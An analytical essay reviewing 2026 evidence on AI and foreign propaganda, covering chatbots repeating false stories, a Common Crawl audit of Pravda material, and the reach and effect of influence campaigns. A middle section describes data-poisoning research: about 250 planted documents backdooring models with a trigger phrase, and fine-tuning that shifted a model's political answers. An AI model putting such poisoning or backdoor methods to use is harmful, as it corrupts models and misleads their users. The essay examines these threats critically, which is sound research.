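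- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR's test is the most useful of these because it included a comparison with ordinary search. The chatbots challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, while someone who reads only the summary may see more.

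### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. The next morning, NewsGuard found Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeating the claim. The Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

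No developer could have trained a model on the video overnight, so the claim almost certainly came through retrieval. There was also little to contradict it at the time. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), which reported that the real man named in the video denied being the speaker, is dated 21 October.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots or just benefited from them. Either way, the case differs from the one Brooking described, because a large human audience saw the falsehood before chatbots repeated it. Blocking the Pravda sites would probably not have helped, since the video spread from an account on X.

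### The audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab turned to training data in April 2026 with *Pravda in the pipeline*, which credits Brooking as a contributor. The researchers first searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, for material from known propaganda outlets and operations. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items.

They then tested whether a model had memorised any of it by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weights model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. A base model has not yet been trained to be a conversational assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. If it produces the rest of the article word for word, it was almost certainly trained on a copy.

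| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No meaningful test possible, as most articles are newer than the model's data |
| January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 archived copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
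| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelganger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text in every case checked | Nothing reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One reproduced almost word for word, along with some firms' phone numbers and addresses |

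The number of Pravda pages in the archive grew about a thousandfold in a year, but from almost nothing. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl of two billion items, they would be one item in 50,000, and their share of the whole archive is smaller. DFRLab calls the number "paltry" yet concludes that it "will almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy. The audit does not test that prediction. Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the audit shows that developers who use Common Crawl are exposed to Pravda but does not show that any model has learned from it.

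The RT result is stronger evidence because it shows that state propaganda passed through Meta's filters and into a model. But a model that can reproduce an article will not necessarily answer that the story is true when asked. DFRLab argues that the laboratory story could have an outsized influence because few non-Russian outlets covered it, but Alyukov and colleagues count it among the claims that reputable media had widely debunked.

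The failures also have more than one possible explanation. Meta may have filtered out Doppelganger's site, or Llama may have learned from its pages without memorising any of them. Glassbridge's articles failed because its web designers had built the pages in a way that Common Crawl's crawler could not read. The crawler could read the press releases on the same sites, and at least one entered the training data.

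In January, Brooking had written that the strategy was working. The audit he contributed to found that success varied greatly, "often by chance". His statement was true of retrieval, since chatbots had cited Pravda pages, but DFRLab had no example of a model that had learned from Pravda during training.

### How much text it takes to change a model

Brooking and DFRLab both relied on an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues describe it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at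 every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of documents mattered more than the proportion, so Pravda's small share of Common Crawl is not reassuring in itself.

But making a model produce gibberish after a secret phrase is very different from changing its account of a war. The phrase is rare, so almost nothing else in the training data teaches the model to respond to it differently. A false story about who shelled a Ukrainian monastery has to compete with every accurate report of the attack. In other experiments, Souly and colleagues used a phrase to make models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. None of their experiments changed what a model said about events.

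They also did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German, which casts doubt on DFRLab's statement that a full retrain is the only fix. DFRLab also called the 13-billion-parameter models "very large", but the Llama model in its audit has about 30 times as many parameters.

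Better evidence for Brooking's concern comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a training dataset derived from Common Crawl for text matching Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language portion. That share is hundreds of times larger than Pravda's, though the comparison is rough because DFRLab measured Pravda's share against documents in all languages.

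Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions than the original almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

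This is much closer to what Brooking fears, because the training changed how the model described a government without relying on a secret phrase. But it doesn't show that Pravda can do the same in English. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the new articles had less to compete with, and the researchers do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They also think the Chinese influence on existing models has so far been unintentional. A state that controls its own press may shape a model's answers in its national language without trying to, but a foreign network writing in English has to compete with a vast free press.

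### The two-year lag

Brooking's estimate of a two-year lag is too long if it means the gap between the end of a model's training data and its release. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, seven months after its data ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about ten months after its knowledge cutoff around the end of September 2024. Brooking's example, that many models in January 2026 still lacked the result of the November 2024 US election, implies a lag of at least 14 months. The lag reaches two years mainly when people keep using a model long after its release.

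His forecast that the effects would begin to appear in 2026 is compatible with a shorter lag. A model released in November 2026 with a ten-month gap would have training data up to January 2026, late enough to include the 40,000 Pravda pages if its developer had kept them. However, the chatbots in NPR's test all had web access, and the Talarico claim was far too new to have come from training. These cases show that chatbots repeated propaganda in 2026, but they are not evidence that planted training data had begun to affect their answers.

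### Auditing and filtering

Brooking was largely right that outsiders cannot audit a deployed model, although they can detect some of what it has memorised. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them. Such a test can show that a model was trained on certain text, but it cannot show that a model was not, or how much the text changed its answers.

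Inspecting the data before training is easier. *Pravda in the pipeline* recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and filter out harmful material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions from its training data. They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data too, but outsiders cannot check whether its filters catch Pravda's pages.

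## What measurements of scale, reach and effect show

Campaigns aimed at people are easier to measure than the influence of planted text on a model. Researchers have measured how much propagandists published before and after adopting AI, how many people responded, and how the public conversation changed. In his comments on the 2024 US election, Brooking distinguished the volume of foreign interference from its consequences, and the measurements mostly support that distinction.

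### Scale

The operators of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, make fake news reports under the logos of real media organisations. They also email fakes to fact-checkers, probably to distract them from other work. Reset Tech, a London non-profit, and CheckFirst counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in a later eight-month period, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article. Output rose almost fourfold, from about 19 items a month to 73. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the later period began in September 2024 and that the operators sent over 700 emails and used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

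The researchers attributed the rise to free consumer AI tools and said that the operators had made a majority of the 587 items with AI's help. If that was only slightly more than half, the operators were also making about 36 items a month without AI, nearly double their earlier monthly total, so they must also have had more staff or money. They also made several items about the same story, so a fourfold rise in items does not mean four times as many stories.

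A fake American news site called DC Weekly provides better evidence, because researchers know almost to the day when its Russian operators adopted AI. Until 20 September 2023, they copied articles nearly word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that described an article's tone as critical of US support for the war in Ukraine. Other notes showed they had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

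Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of the site's articles and found that daily output rose 2.4-fold after the switch. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They could not rule out other simultaneous changes inside the operation.

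They also concluded that AI had broadened the site's coverage. They measured this by entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, which they call almost double. Because entropy was measured within each article, the rise is weak evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The wider choice of sources is more convincing evidence, since the operators could now translate Russian articles and give mainstream American ones the slant they wanted.

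Both cases support the expectation that AI would increase output, but neither count includes the operators' costs, so they do not show how much cheaper AI was than hiring more people.

### Reach

Operation Overload's extra output does not seem to have brought it a larger audience. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) identified roughly 300 of its accounts active in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73 per cent of the posts sampled, up from 20 per cent in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90 per cent. The remaining posts drew no notable response from real users, and those on Bluesky averaged less than one like each. One TikTok account posing as a Euronews journalist had nearly 300,000 views, but ISD thought bots produced most, if not all, of the operation's apparent engagement on X and TikTok.

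Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to make campaigns harder to detect. ISD's figures suggest that campaigns can become easier to detect when operators use AI mainly to publish more, because a platform's automated systems can easily flag large numbers of similar posts, boosted by bots.

In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Dina Sadek and Margot Fulde-Hardy of Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, compared the 2023 predictions with nine campaigns. They concluded that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but that its quality remained low and few real users engaged with it. The lips of Spamouflage's synthetic presenters did not match their words. The operators of a Chinese network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. CopyCop's operators set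 up more than 200 websites in 2025, but their posts received minimal engagement.

Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, fits their conclusion less well. Its operators made more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers, and the videos drew 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 each on average. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the network failed to gain organic engagement because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. But many people watch videos without commenting. Unless bots supplied most of the views, Shadow Play reached a considerable audience, and the lack of comments is weak evidence of whether viewers believed what they saw.

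OpenAI has different evidence about these campaigns because it can see what operators ask its models to do. In May 2024 it described five covert operations that had used its models and rated none above 2 on the six-step breakout scale, which DFRLab also used in its election tracker. In August 2026 it exposed a more elaborate campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces to Russia the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute.

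The institute's website contained copied academic papers, an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and a list of affiliated experts. Jessica Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included her colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never heard of the institute. The operators had ChatGPT write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook and other platforms, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of level three. Brandt was more concerned about the institute itself, which would have been harder to promote in several languages without AI. She thought AI was accelerating foreign influence operations, "if not wholly revolutionizing" them.

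Six weeks later OpenAI reported two much more successful operations, rating a Russian one in Latin America at 5 and an Iranian one at 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center through a fictitious woman, Mia Clark. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though the articles often drew few comments.

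These operations show that a campaign can succeed when its operators use AI, but AI does not seem to explain most of the Russian campaign's success. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content. They may have used other companies' models for some of it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of what the Social Research Center published was original research by Latin American employees who did not know they worked for Russians. ChatGPT did help the operators forge supposedly leaked documents.

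The rating of 5 also warrants caution. Fact-checks and official denials are good evidence of reach because they show that journalists and officials noticed a story, but they do not show how many Bolivians expected to lose their water.

### Effect: the false stories about Zelensky

The best measurement of a campaign's effect comes from research on Storm-1516, the Russian group that researchers linked to the Talarico video. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) examines 11 false stories that the group released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as yachts, a vineyard or a Bugatti.

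Storm-1516 spreads such stories by narrative laundering, a method Russian propagandists have used since the Soviet era. Someone first places the story online, perhaps on a fake news site such as DC Weekly. Paid influencers then repeat it to communities likely to believe it, until ordinary users pass it on without knowing where it came from. Viginum examined 77 of the group's stories and found no widespread use of bots to promote them.

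The stories were unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky together with a Bugatti or Cartier before. Warren and colleagues counted all posts on X that named Zelensky or his wife, then worked out what share also contained a story's keywords. They did this for the four weeks before each release, the week of release and the four weeks after it, which gave them 99 observations. They then fitted the equation

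y(i,t) = a(i) + B0·Week0 + B1·Week1 + B2·Week2 + B3·Week3 + B4·Week4 + e(i,t)

Here y is the share for story i in week t, a is that story's average share before its release, and e is the part left unexplained. Each B is the average change from a, in the week of release (B0) or one to four weeks later.

They repeated the calculation with Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches. For each story, they divided the score for searches that combined Zelensky's name with the story's keywords by the score for all searches about him. They also had GPT-4o mini classify 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption in general had increased.

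| | Posts containing the story's keywords | Posts implying that Zelensky is corrupt | Searches for the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | No clear change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | No clear change | No clear change | +0.8 points |

The results for corruption are the most important because they show that the false stories added to other accusations rather than simply replacing them. The share of posts that implied corruption rose by about two-thirds in the week a story was released. Each rise was brief, but there were 11 in 78 weeks, and together they raised the average share over the whole period by about 10 per cent. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts that supported the accusation of corruption outnumbered posts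 that debunked it by more than 27 to one.

The searches suggest that real people were paying attention. Bots can inflate the number of posts on X, but they have little reason to look up Zelensky and Cartier on Google. The searches don't show whether people believed the story, though, and some were presumably checking whether it was true.

The estimates assume that nothing else raised the same subject in the same week. This is safe for a word like "Bugatti", but less so for corruption in general, since Storm-1516 may release its stories when Ukraine's finances are already in the news. The classifier also found only 58 per cent of the posts that human coders had marked as implying corruption, although 87 per cent of its flags were correct.

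### Why propaganda may not need to persuade

Warren and colleagues did not measure whether anyone thought worse of Zelensky. They argue that propaganda can succeed by changing what people discuss, even if it doesn't change their opinions. Linvill said in an interview with Tech Policy Press, "They're not trying to change what anybody thinks, they're trying to change the conversation" (Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Earlier research on Twitter found that American legislators tend to take up the issues the public is discussing and respond especially to their own supporters. A legislator who sees supporters discussing Zelensky's supposed yachts may conclude that they oppose aid to Ukraine, even if the supporters' opinions haven't changed.

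Their study also gives a reason to doubt earlier findings of no effect, such as Bail and colleagues' comparison of Twitter users who had and had not interacted with Russian trolls. Someone who never saw the original post may still hear the story from a friend. If both groups have heard it, comparing them will show little difference even if the story influenced both.

I find the argument about legislators plausible but incomplete. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story soon after its release and used it to attack funding for Ukraine, but she may have opposed the funding anyway. Warren and colleagues established that the stories affected public conversation, but they do not show that any legislator changed a vote because of them, so an effect on policy is still a hypothesis.

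Warren and colleagues' result supports *LikeWar*'s argument about attention better than most of the evidence from 2026. They go further than Singer and Brooking, since in their account an invented story may matter even if people don't believe it. Their evidence supports Brooking's emphasis on recommendation algorithms less strongly. The algorithms may well have helped, but Storm-1516 also paid people who already had large followings.

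### What AI contributed to the effect

None of this measures the effect of AI. According to NewsGuard, Storm-1516 uses AI personas alongside forged documents, fake websites and influencers. Warren and colleagues did not compare stories made with AI against stories made without it. A story about a Bugatti, for example, could have spread without AI, through paid influencers, with a forged invoice and a human actor.

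Wack and colleagues ran a more direct test with twenty DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. They showed the articles to 880 American adults, who read one and said how far they agreed with its main claim. Readers of both sets agreed substantially more than people who had not read the articles. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the website equally credible with either set.

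AI therefore let the operators publish more than twice as much, with no apparent loss or gain in how persuasive each article was. The total effect could have grown if the extra articles had found readers, but the survey could not test that because the researchers supplied the readers. The survey also compared articles by professional partisan writers with those from GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model might do better, particularly against the clumsy English of a typical troll.

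These methods would also miss the harm fakes do by making people doubt genuine evidence. To measure it, researchers would have to test whether people who had recently seen fakes were less willing to believe authentic photographs or recordings.

### GoLaxy and autonomous agents

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and now directs an institute at Vanderbilt University, sees a much larger change. He told reporters in 2025 that propagandists could now develop and deliver material "at a scale that we've never seen before", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*. Vanderbilt researchers had obtained leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company closely aligned with its government's interests. The documents described synthetic personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences. GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117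 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

According to Lawfare's description of a podcast with two of the researchers, GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles. This closely resembles the personalised MADCOM that Singer and Brooking described in 2018. If Warren and colleagues are right about legislators, a propagandist might only need to mislead a few thousand influential people about what everyone else is saying, rather than reach the whole population.

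It is much less certain that GoLaxy has done this successfully. Axios could not verify the documents, and the company denies the claims. Companies also tend to exaggerate what their products can do. The documents reportedly link the personas to Taiwan's January 2024 election and the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, one of the tools named, came out only in January 2025, so any personas in those campaigns must have relied on something else. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote in November 2025 that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign.

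Stronger evidence of automation appeared in 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, Iran, China and groups in Israel used AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to run every stage of influence campaigns. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, but the campaigns were "crude". The agents ran on Chinese models, usually with the safeguards switched off. Anyone can download these models, so no AI company could have banned the operators' accounts as OpenAI did.

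A few weeks later, Walulya (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The two accounts may be compatible, because Walulya reserves "swarm" for systems that persist, coordinate and adapt, and a few hundred crude agents may not qualify.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), a Georgetown University researcher who took part in the podcast about GoLaxy, reports that propagandists now use AI for more than writing posts. She describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. She credits AI with increasing both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. That is close to Brooking's position in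 2024. DiResta is more impressed by the campaigns' quality than Sadek and Fulde-Hardy were a year earlier, and models had improved considerably in between.

AI agents could do much of the remaining work in a campaign, including opening accounts and coordinating posts, but the accounts would still start with no followers. Storm-1516 solved that problem by paying influencers, and the Russian operators in Latin America did so partly by hiring researchers who believed their employer was real.
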